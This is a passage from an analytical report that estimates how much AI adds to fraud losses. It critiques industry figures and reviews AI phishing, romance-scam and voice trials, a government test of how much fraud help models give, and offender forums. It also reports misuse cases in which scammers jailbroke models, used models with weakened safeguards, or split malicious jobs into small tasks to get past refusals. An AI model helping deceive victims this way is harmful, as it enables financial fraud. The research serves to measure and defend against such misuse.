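Forecasts also depend on the choice of data. Deloitte's *Authorized push payment fraud* uses 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories to forecast losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves. It projects that losses will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16 per cent a year, half the rate of the other forecast. Deloitte advises banks on fraud and, according to Biometric Update, tells them to respond with AI tools, outside partners and new staff.

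### Deepfake growth and the one-in-four poll

Articles about the $40 billion forecast often add a growth rate for deepfakes. ID Tech Wire's *Deepfakes Could Push Financial Fraud Losses to $40B by 2027* reports that deepfake incidents in financial technology rose by 700 per cent in 2023. That eightfold rise could be from 5 to 40 or from 5,000 to 40,000. Figures like this typically come from companies that check customers' identities, for example by comparing a live video with a passport photo. If such a company doubles its checks and its new software detects four times the share of fakes, its count rises eightfold with no change in how often offenders try. Most of the incidents it counts are also attempts it stopped, so they cost nobody any money.

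The most familiar number on voice cloning comes from the antivirus company McAfee, whose press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, reports in its title that one in four adults had been "impacted". This figure adds the 10 per cent who said they had been targets to the 15 per cent who said it had happened to someone they knew, so one target with many friends could be counted several times.

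The two percentages are hard to reconcile. If a tenth of all adults had been targets, someone with ten friends who would mention such a call would have a 65 per cent chance of knowing a target. For only 15 per cent to know one, the average person would need fewer than two such friends. Targets may be concentrated in certain families or social circles, but a simpler explanation is that many of the 10 per cent had experienced something else or answered carelessly. McAfee surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries online during one week of April 2023. In the American web panel that Cantor and colleagues later tested, an implausibly large number of people also said they had paid someone posing as family or a friend.

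Respondents also could not know whether a voice was a clone. SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes*, which covers McAfee's next poll, gives the example of a call that people "believed was actually a voice clone".

McAfee also reported that 77 per cent of victims lost money. If these victims are the 10 per cent, nearly 8 per cent of adults had lost money to a cloned voice by April 2023. Yet McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* describes the scam as a threat its staff first observed early that year. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* restated the result as 77 per cent of people who received such a call. Hardly any scam succeeds that often, so people probably remember the calls that cost them money and forget the ones they hung up on. McAfee sells identity protection, which its summary of the poll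 recommends.

### The Consumer Federation's $119 billion

The Consumer Federation of America published its estimate in March 2026 and explained each step, so readers can check it. The federation divided the $16.6 billion in losses reported to IC3 for 2024 by a reporting rate of 14 per cent, the share of victims in the 2017 fraud survey who told the police. It concluded that Americans lose at least $119 billion a year to online scams and crimes.

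The Federation's report lists other rates it could have used, and the table shows the total each would give. The last row uses Morgan's data instead.

| Reporting rate | What it measures | Implied losses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Victims who told a government agency (FTC surveys) | $638bn |
| 10–12% | Cybercrime victims who complained to IC3, by its then head's estimate | $138–166bn |
| 14% | Fraud victims who told the police (2017 survey) | $119bn |
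| 26% | People who lost money online and told law enforcement (Pew Research Center, 2025) | $64bn |
| 43% | People who reported a scam attempt to any relevant authority (IPX1031, a financial company) | $39bn |
| 45% | Share of the money lost by victims who told the police (2017 survey) | $37bn |

The Federation prefers 14 per cent because it comes from a large national survey and measures reporting to law enforcement, as IC3's data do. It calls the choice conservative because several other studies found lower rates, which would give higher totals. But Pew's 26 per cent also measures reporting to law enforcement, is eight years newer and covers only people who lost money online, so it seems a closer match for IC3 complaints. That higher rate would give a lower total, so the $119 billion isn't a minimum.

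A bigger problem is that the Federation applies 14 per cent, which is a share of victims, to dollars. It acknowledges that people with larger losses may report more often, but says that no established national estimate measures the difference. A rough estimate can be made from Morgan's tables. Victims who told the police lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for the others. They made up 14 per cent of victims but lost 45 per cent of the money, and dividing the reported losses by 45 per cent instead of 14 gives $37 billion.

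That figure is not reliable either. It depends on the losses of about 90 people, and the survey capped the largest amounts to protect respondents' privacy and left out companies, which IC3 includes. Telling the police is also different from complaining to IC3, which Morgan counts among the federal consumer agencies, and only 10.2 per cent of victims told any of those agencies. The share of money reported to IC3 could therefore be well below 45 per cent, which would push the total back up. The FTC's range for consumer fraud in the same year, $31 billion to $196 billion, better reflects the uncertainty.

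The Federation supports its $119 billion estimate with a poll by IPX1031, in which 30 per cent of adults said they had been scam victims, with average losses of $1,600. Applied to 267 million adults, those figures give $128 billion. But the poll took the mean of unverified answers, which Florêncio and Herley warn about, so the two totals may be close by coincidence.

The multiplier is a bigger problem in the Federation's figures for individual states. Residents of the District of Columbia reported $292 million in losses, more than residents of Ohio, which has about 17 times the population. A few very large cases may be responsible. The Federation multiplies those losses by 7.1 like all the others, as though each case had about six unreported counterparts, and estimates a loss of $2,965 for every resident of the District.

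The Federation is a non-profit group with no product to sell, but its report calls for new legal duties on social media platforms, and a large total helps that case. The foreword says AI is "supercharging" scams. The calculation doesn't separate losses that involve AI from other losses, so the $119 billion total can't show whether this is true.

### What companies know that victims don't report

Security companies could reasonably object if researchers dismissed their data. A mail filter records messages that no one opened, let alone reported, and firms that trace cryptocurrency can find payments from victims who told nobody. No survey or complaint site can match that coverage. The problem with SlashNext's 1,265 per cent figure was that it lacked a denominator, which the company could presumably have supplied.

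Some companies let outsiders work with their data. Barracuda's emails became useful evidence about AI once Hao and colleagues measured how often their detectors were wrong. APWG pools reports from its members and sends them more than two billion data items a month for research, security software and investigations. Clayton describes a scheme at Cambridge that shares data with more than 25 research groups and offers to pass on other organisations' data too. The scheme already has the legal agreements and handles the background checks and paperwork, which removes one of the usual reasons for refusing to share data.

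Commercial interest doesn't always inflate the numbers. APWG's contributors include companies that sell protection against phishing, yet it headlined its 2023 report with a drop in phishing from its record high. Banks may prefer fraud to look small. A British payments trade body put online card fraud at £135 million for 2010, and Anderson and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, partly because a bank that wrongly rejects a customer's claim records no loss. They also suspect that bank losses fell after 2008 partly because banks shifted the cost to shops and cardholders.

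Vendors could publish how many messages they scanned in each period, and repeat the count for only the customers they had throughout. This wouldn't reveal customers' emails, which they can't publish, or how their detectors work, which they may want to hide from attackers.

### A test for any fraud figure

1. What does it count? Find the earliest document that contains the number, and check whether it refers to attempts, people targeted, victims or dollars.
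2. Out of how many? A percentage rise is of little use without the count at the start and the number of messages, identity checks or people examined in both periods.
3. How much could one person change it? For a survey total, multiply the largest answer by the number of people each respondent represents. If the publisher gives neither the largest answer nor the median, don't rely on the total.
4. Does the multiplier fit? A reporting rate should come from the same crime, place, period and receiving body, and a rate used to scale up dollars should itself be a share of dollars.
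5. What would the number have been without AI? If the publisher offers no estimate, the figure may describe fraud or the use of AI in fraud, but not uplift.
6. Who benefits if people believe it? The publisher may still be right, so look for a count by someone who would benefit from a different answer.

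## Experiments that compare attacks with and without AI

Industry totals can't show how much fraud there would have been without AI, but researchers can compare attacks with and without it on a small scale. They send mock scam messages, randomly choosing who gets one written by AI, and record what each person does. Each message has its own link, so a server logs every click whether or not the recipient tells anyone. The researchers also know which messages involved AI because they created the messages.

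Random assignment also removes the confounding that biases comparisons between gangs, because the same team sends all the messages and assigns recipients at random. But a trial usually measures only one step of a fraud, such as a click, and nobody loses any money.

### A trial with 7,700 university employees

The most informative trial so far is by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing awareness training. Some emails were generic, with the same text for everyone, and others were personalised with information from a web search about the recipient. People and language models each produced both kinds, which gives four conditions.

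| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0 per cent is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of delivered emails it would be 10.4 per cent.)

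The two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by a model, had a combined click rate of 3.9 per cent, with no detectable difference between them. Personalising an email with AI cost about $0.03 for searches and computing. To personalise emails by hand, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes looking up each recipient and two minutes writing, or nearly 12 hours for 100 people.

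Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compare differ. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. About 600 of the people who got generic emails did have public information, and they clicked more often than the rest. Averaging the published rates for these people gives about 6.8 per cent for the AI-written generic email and 4.9 per cent for the other generic email, or roughly 6 per cent overall. Compared with that, personalisation by AI raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. This comparison is fairer, though the figure is less precise because the comparison group is small.

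The comparison between AI and handwritten personalisation doesn't have this problem, because recipients from the same pool were randomly assigned to one or the other. The handwritten emails went to 99 people, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 per cent. Even 17 per cent is well above the 10 per cent for the AI emails. But one expert wrote all the handwritten emails, and other writers might do better or worse.

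Giving the models more information about a person did not make their emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent of the AI-personalised emails, compared with more than 12 per cent for everyone else. They clicked on these emails hardly more often than similar people clicked on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models were given a long profile, they paraphrased more and included fewer of its details in the email.

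### What the attacker would have done otherwise

The click rate with AI was higher than with mass mailing but less than half the rate a skilled person achieved. AI's effect should be measured against what the attacker would have done without it, which depends largely on cost.

Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people with public profiles and can hire a skilled writer for $12 an hour. The writer takes seven minutes per email, so each one costs $1.40. At the trial's click rates, rounded, mass mailing would get 60 clicks at almost no cost, AI would get 100 clicks for $30, and the writer would get 240 clicks for $1,400. The attacker picks the most profitable method, which depends on the average amount of money a click brings in.

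| Takings per click | Best method without AI | Best method with AI | Change in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.75 | Mass mailing | Mass mailing | 0 |
| $0.75 to $7.78 | Mass mailing | AI | +40 |
| $7.78 to $9.79 | By hand | AI | −140 |
| Over $9.79 | By hand | By hand | 0 |

Without AI, hiring the writer costs $1,400 more than mass mailing and gets 180 more clicks, so it is worthwhile if each click brings in more than $7.78. When AI is available, the writer costs $1,370 more than using AI and gets only 140 more clicks, so each click has to bring in at least $9.79. An attacker who earns between these two amounts per click will switch from the writer to AI, making more profit but deceiving fewer people. The same tool, with the same click rate, can therefore have positive, negative or zero uplift, depending on how much the attacker earns per click.

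The example assumes a fixed list of targets. AI looks much more dangerous if the attacker has plenty of targets but little labour. A 40-hour week of the writer's time costs $480 and produces about 343 emails and 82 clicks. The same $480 would buy 16,000 AI emails, which would produce 1,600 clicks, more than 19 times as many. In Murray and colleagues' terms, efficacy uplift is 0.42 and volume uplift is 47. Czybik and colleagues write that AI "clearly surpasses manual efforts in both effectiveness and efficiency", but the claim about effectiveness holds only if it refers to total clicks rather than clicks per email, and if the attacker can find 16,000 people with public profiles whom other gangs haven't already made unresponsive.

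### Smaller trials, larger effects

Earlier trials found much higher click rates. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and others tested emails on 112 participants. Emails that people had designed with a set of psychological rules did far better than emails by GPT-4. A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that AI emails did about as well as emails by people. They divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups, which received either an ordinary scam email, an email by human experts, an email that AI had researched and written by itself, or an AI email that a person had checked and could edit.

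| Trial | Ordinary scam email | Written by a skilled person | Personalised or written by AI | AI and a person together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 24.2% | 10.0% | not tested |

Each group in the 2024 trial had only about 25 members, so the result of 54 per cent for both people and AI is compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The human experts wrote a single email, about research jobs for students, and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each email to one person. The trial therefore doesn't show how well an expert would have done with the same information about each recipient, which Czybik and colleagues tested.

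Recruitment probably explains much of the difference in absolute rates. Heiding and colleagues told participants that they would receive targeted marketing emails, so participants expected tailored messages from strangers. The German employees had received a warning about phishing a week before the emails began.

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They had measured how often people clicked but not how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed that rate from ordinary online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35. Combining it with an industry estimate of $136 for each successful attack, they estimated that AI was up to 50 times as profitable as conventional phishing. But an attacker who could earn US wages elsewhere would lose $11 an hour by using AI at the low rate and gain $310 an hour at the high rate.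 Once the cost of building the system is included, an attacker paid at Russian wages would have to target 2,859 people to break even at the high rate and 54,123 at the low rate.

Their assumptions also place such an attacker in the table of takings per click. At $136 per success, a click is worth $0.82 at the low rate, $3.20 at the median and $10.74 at the high rate. In the example with 1,000 targets, AI would add 40 clicks at the first two values and none at the third. Whether AI makes a difference in this example therefore depends on the step from click to money, which is unmeasured.

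*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a later trial on older people, whom offenders often target. Each of the 108 volunteers, all in California, received one to three AI-written emails, and 12 of them (11 per cent) clicked on a link. The paper describes these 12 as "compromised", though they lost nothing and gave away no passwords. More importantly, nobody in the trial received an email written by a person, so the result doesn't show whether the AI emails did better or worse than human-written ones would have, and it can't be used to estimate uplift.

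### Long conversations

Many of the largest losses come from frauds in which the offender talks to the victim for weeks. Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders and also ran an experiment on the trust-building part of romance scams. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages.

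This is the only result here in which AI clearly beat people at persuasion, but it rests on small numbers. The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. A standard test for paired answers puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at between 3 and 18 per cent, depending on how many of the four also installed the AI's app. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for the productivity tool.

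The most important limitation is that the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their work duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and, in the compounds, face threats if they miss their quotas. A comparison with real scammers would probably have shown a smaller advantage for AI, or none. Compound workers also already use ChatGPT, so neither the human nor the AI partners quite match current practice.

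The study had other limits that could bias the result in either direction. Volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so nobody could stop replying, the way most targets of a real scam do. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say had nothing to do with the study. On the other hand, the volunteers were mostly well educated, and a real operation would drop unpromising targets early and spend its time on lonely or trusting ones.

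### Voice calls

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with voices. The 4,100 participants, all American adults, heard recordings of scam calls or read transcripts. Some calls used AI voices and others used human ones. Across five types of scam, 16.5 per cent of participants said they would or might do what the caller asked. The figure reached 36 per cent for calls in which the caller posed as a relative in distress.

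Participants only imagined getting the call, so the 36 per cent could be too low or too high. They heard a stranger's supposed relative, while Ruth had her own grandson to worry about, and real victims like her may be more likely to comply. But participants also had nothing to lose by saying "maybe", and the figure includes everyone who was unsure. The survey of Dutch entrepreneurs about reporting ransomware showed that stated intentions can be far from what people actually do.

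The comparison between voices is more useful than the percentages, because all participants faced the same artificial situation. The best AI voices scored about as high as human voices for persuasiveness, and occasionally slightly higher. Persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else the researchers measured. Listening tests such as those by Bhatti and colleagues are therefore less relevant to losses than they seem, because a caller can be persuasive even if the listener suspects the voice is synthetic.

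Heiding and colleagues conclude from the voice experiment that the main danger is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They calculate that calls made by people at US wages lose money, while calls made by several AI models would be profitable. This comparison is sensible for callers in the US, but the same voice system might save no money for a scam compound that uses trafficked labour.

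Researchers can't ethically take money from participants, but they can study lawful businesses that phone people to get them to pay. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity to measure how much borrowers actually repaid after calls about overdue consumer loans. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. Handing the borrowers over to human callers after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1 per cent less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

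Choi and colleagues measured payments, and their result is the opposite of what Gressel and colleagues found with a free app. People may readily do an AI system a small favour but refuse to give it money, and none of the fraud trials can rule this out. Choi and colleagues' result may not carry over to fraud, because a borrower who really owes money is in a different position from someone who believes a grandson is in jail, and voice systems have improved since the study.

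### How much help text models give

All these trials test messages on the people who receive them. The British AI Security Institute instead tested how much help an offender can get from a model. Its researchers ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 text models. In the full paper, Mai and colleagues explain that each conversation consisted of 12 fixed prompts covering six stages of a fraud, from planning to expansion. Police and policy experts helped write a six-point scale for *actionability*, or how directly an offender could use the answer. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts fairly well, though slightly less closely than they agreed with one another.

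Of the responses, 88.5 per cent scored low on actionability, and 5.6 per cent contained material that looked ready to use. On a second scale, for information beyond what a web search would provide, 7.5 per cent scored high. The Institute's summary gives the last two figures as "5 to 7 percent" and attributes these responses "almost entirely" to open models with weakened safeguards.

The paper's numbers fit that description less well. Two of the 14 models had weakened safeguards, and 22.5 per cent of their responses scored high on actionability. If all 14 models answered about the same number of prompts, these two produced a little under 60 per cent of those high scores. On the information scale, 10.7 per cent of their responses scored high, which would be only about a fifth of the high scores on that scale. Weakened safeguards clearly increased the amount of material offenders could use directly,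 but other models must have produced some of the high scores.

The newest models in the evaluation date from 2025, and models have become much more capable since. The Institute found no sign that larger or newer models gave more help, so their age is less of a concern. But the 14 models cover a short period, and the finding might not hold for systems that can carry out tasks instead of answering questions. The tests also left out images, voice and video.

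### From clicks to losses

To estimate how much harm AI adds, an analyst would have to follow the effect measured in a trial through the later stages of the fraud. Among the same 1,000 people with public profiles, mass mailing gets 60 clicks and AI personalisation gets 100. If 10 per cent of the 60 go on to pay, mass mailing produces 6 payments. The extra 40 people may be warier later on, because it took a better email to draw them in. If only 5 per cent of them pay, they add 2 payments, for a total of 8. But if the gang has only enough bank accounts in other people's names to receive 7 payments, AI raises the total from 6 to 7.

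| Measured at | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 16% |
| Payments victims would make | 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 10% |
| Payments the gang can receive | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 6% |

The last column uses the formula for the attributable share, assuming that AI is involved in 40 per cent of losses. Using the trial's click ratio as the effect on losses would overstate the share almost threefold.

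The ratio could also grow at later steps if AI helps offenders with those too. The little evidence on this comes from *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of phishing emails within a large educational organisation. Of the people who got an email written by a person, 10.1 per cent clicked and 3.6 per cent entered data on the fake page. For AI-written emails, the figures were 12.7 and 5.1 per cent. The AI rate was 1.26 times the human rate for clicks and 1.44 times for data entry. However, only 25 people in the human-written group and 35 in the AI group entered data, and chance could explain the differences in both overall rates. In both groups, well over half of those who clicked did not enter data.

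None of these trials test whether scammers can move more money or recruit more people, and both are bottlenecks. If AI doubled the number of victims ready for the final step of a romance scam, losses would double only if the scam compound could find twice as many of the senior staff who handle that step, or if its current senior staff had been idle half the time. A compound with a fixed number of senior staff might choose the richest victims, and losses would then rise by a smaller percentage than the number of people who trusted their chat partner.

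Email filters and banks also stop some scams before the victim loses money. Czybik and colleagues had their server added to the university's list of approved senders to make sure their emails got through. This seems to have made little difference, because the university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it. In the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, by contrast, email programs blocked the ordinary scam email until the team toned it down. Real mass mailings would do worse than the 12 per cent that the toned-down email achieved, so the trial may understate AI's advantage over them. One of the older volunteers who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the payment. If banks stop the same share of payments with and without AI, the ratio of losses with AI to losses without it stays the same,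 but the amount of harm AI adds falls.

Consent and ethics rules affect the results in ways that are hard to correct. Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound because of their advance warning, and they cite an experiment in which people clicked more often without one. This argument is reasonable for the rates but not for the ratio between them. The university's training had used password-reset emails much like the generic one in the trial, so staff may have been especially good at spotting it. If a warning protects people from generic emails more than from personal ones, it would make AI look more effective than it is against people without training.

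The effect may also wear off. Two similar training emails at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, while the comparable one in the trial had 4.1 per cent. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff have learned to recognise the type, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop. Personalised emails are still new to most people when a trial tests them. Each recipient also got only one email. If ten gangs use the same method on the same 1,000 people, they can't each keep gaining 40 extra clicks, or steal savings that another gang has already taken.

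### Would newer models do better?

One objection is that the trials understate uplift because they used old or weak models. This is a good objection to the trial by Czybik and colleagues, which used small open models on local computers for legal and privacy reasons. In a brief test with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The change between the Heiding trials of 2023 and 2024 also suggests that AI is improving fast, although the gap between AI and human experts closed partly because the experts' emails did worse in the second trial. None of the trials appears to have used a model released in 2026.

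The handwritten emails give some idea of what a better model could achieve. Suppose AI matched the expert's 24 per cent and still cost $0.03 an email. In the example with 1,000 targets, any attacker who would otherwise have sent a mass mailing would gain 180 clicks by using AI, instead of 40, provided each click was worth more than about $0.17 to them. There would no longer be a range of click values in which AI reduces the number of people deceived, because attackers who replaced the writer with AI would not lose any clicks. They would also save $1,370, which they could spend on reaching more people.

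Models might eventually do better than the 24 per cent achieved with seven minutes of an expert's time. But even with a better email, the gang in the example would still have enough accounts for only 7 payments. The number of added losses would then depend on how quickly offenders could expand the rest of the business, which no trial with volunteers can measure.

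## Evidence from the offenders' side

Offenders leave traces, including forum posts, payments and conversations with chatbots, that researchers can study even if no victim reports anything.

### What offenders discuss on hacking forums

Hughes and colleagues searched their collection of underground forum posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers closely read 3,203 of them. One of them also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

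The researchers chose some of these threads at random and had a language model pick out others about "vibe coding", which means getting AI to write software from plain-language instructions. The model's selection was longer and more detailed but, on its own, "wholly misleading", because a search for criminals who code with AI will find some however rare they are. The model flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the threads, and other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

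Offenders adopted AI earliest in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to collect advertising money. Some of these schemes made a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of tedious work. Some romance scammers used generated pictures and messages, and one person described answering targets in a cloned voice. Discussion of deepfakes in fraud against companies was mostly speculation about news stories.

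Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026 and read 575 from the enlarged collection. From January 2026, coding with Claude became common on the forums, mainly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Many newcomers complained that they couldn't get it to produce anything useful, and the researchers conclude that only people who were already skilled used it effectively. Others finished a program with AI's help but found no way to make money from it.

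The threads also suggest two effects, neither of them quantified, that a count of AI-assisted crimes would miss. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead, and that other targets have become more suspicious. If they are right, AI is also preventing some fraud, which would lower net uplift. Hughes and colleagues also suspect that programmers who lose their jobs to AI may turn to crime. The harm they did would count as uplift even if they never used AI to commit it.

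### A fraud forum in six stages

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked more directly at fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymity network Tor. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and counted the posts and comments that contained any of 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" or "deepfake".

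| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
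| All stages | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

The last two stages, in which offenders take the money and launder it, account for 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI and less than 5 per cent of all posts and comments. At the forum's overall rate they would have had about 52 mentions, but the hacking community pulls that rate up. At the average rate of the other three stages they would have had about 25, so AI comes up about a third as often in the last two stages as in the other three.

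The stages don't match how the largest frauds work. Talking to victims takes up most of the labour in a romance or investment scam, but none of the nine communities specialises in it. Advice on deceiving people would mostly fall under technique. The shortage of AI talk among money launderers is therefore weak evidence of whether chatbots help to win victims' trust.

The count also misses some posts about AI because the published list of expressions doesn't include "AI" by itself. A post saying "I had AI write it" wouldn't be counted. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that police could watch the early stages for advance warning, because AI was first mentioned in the execution stage 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the extraction stage after 27 months. One of these stages has only three mentions and the other five, so a single missed post could change either delay by many months.

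### Talk is not use

A forum may have few posts about a tool because few members use it, or because it is so common that members rarely mention it. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members use chatbots in the first year, and half of them post about it once, for a total of 50 posts. Three years later, 800 members use chatbots but only one in 20 posts about it, for a total of 40. The number of posts has fallen by a fifth even though eight times as many members use chatbots.

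Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined. They think the decline may reflect success, because people stopped asking for advice once the methods worked. On Dread, AI posts in the hacking community drew about as many replies as other posts. In the communities on stolen cards, where AI was a rarer subject, AI posts drew a median of 8 replies, compared with 4 for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues think this means AI has become routine among the hackers but is still a novelty elsewhere.

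If both rising and falling talk can mean adoption, the volume of talk on the forums shows little by itself. Hughes and colleagues have a better argument, which is that when a criminal method works, people on these forums usually sell tools for it, write guides and boast. They found little of this for AI-built malware or for agents that run criminal services. The argument is fairly convincing for specialised tools, but less so for a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, since there would be little to sell.

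The forums in their study are also open to anyone. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see closed groups or larger criminal organisations, and that their data offer little direct insight into AI use in consumer and corporate fraud. A scam compound with its own managers and training has little reason to seek advice on an open forum.

### Inside the compounds

Interviews reach some of the people whom the forums miss. Insiders at scam compounds described daily use of ChatGPT to Gressel and colleagues, and their accounts are much stronger evidence about adoption there than a low keyword count on Dread. However, the interviewees didn't come from a random sample of compounds, and someone who spent the day sending messages may not know how much the operation earned before it had chatbots.

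Frank on Fraud (2025), an industry blog, wrote that the study "suggests AI is accelerating these losses", but the researchers did not measure losses.

Internal records could fill part of this gap. Pixel Envy's *Secrets of a Scam Compound* describes a leak to the magazine WIRED by a man forced to work in a compound in Laos. The leaked material included managers' chats, videos from inside the compound and training guides. Documents like these don't depend on anyone's memory. If a compound's records showed how many targets each worker handled and how much those targets paid, before and after the staff got chatbots, researchers could estimate how AI affected its takings. No such comparison appears to have been published.

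Even then, other things might have changed at the same time. If a scam compound introduced chatbots in the same month that it adopted a new script and added 50 workers, researchers could not tell which of the three had raised its income.

### Case reports from AI companies

AI companies can see offenders at work because the offenders type their requests into the companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably operating in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and make images of forged passports and trading screens. They also used it for office work, including keeping records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines.

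OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mention victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. It gives the total losses as unknown, so nobody can work out how much AI added to them.

Earlier cases show a similar range of uses. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a network that wrote fake job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The agency used both hand-typed prompts and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI calls unusual. Anthropic (2025) reported on a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen card details and a service that sold synthetic identities.

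OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that offenders repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. This agrees with the forum evidence and suggests that many of these operations would have taken money even without AI.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closest to addressing added harm. It defines uplift partly as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is almost this report's definition, and assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, copied login tokens covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. To measure the harm AI added, Anthropic would also have to estimate what the same person would have stolen without the agents and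 how much the theft cost the victims.

Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Hughes and colleagues found beginners struggling with Anthropic's models. Both findings could be accurate because they describe very different groups of offenders. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse", while the forums are full of ordinary members, many of whom never succeed. Because losses have a heavy tail, a few exceptional offenders could add more to total losses than thousands of frustrated beginners.

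The number of published cases doesn't measure how fast misuse is growing. Suppose 50 scam networks use a company's chatbot each year. If its investigators find 5 of them one year and a larger team finds 15 the next, the number of cases triples while the number of networks stays the same. The number of cases found also depends on luck and outside help. For example, OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp.

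A company also sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that offenders may use different models at different points in their work. If a scammer translates messages with ChatGPT and then does the rest with an open model on a private computer, OpenAI sees the translations, but neither it nor any other company sees the rest.

Misuse is harder to catch when the requests look innocent. In one of Anthropic's cases, which did not involve fraud, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less reliably when the user split the job into small tasks. Much of a romance scammer's work already consists of small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic found almost no misuse of its most capable models in the cases it published. Its safeguards may have stopped offenders, offenders may not have needed those models, or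 Anthropic may have missed the misuse.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, AI companies generally keep the underlying data private. Google did so in a January 2025 report on misuse. Companies could compare their lists of banned networks and use the overlap to estimate how many they all missed, a method called capture-recapture. But they also pass leads to one another, which increases the overlap and would probably make the estimate too low.

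### Scammers who buy AI tools

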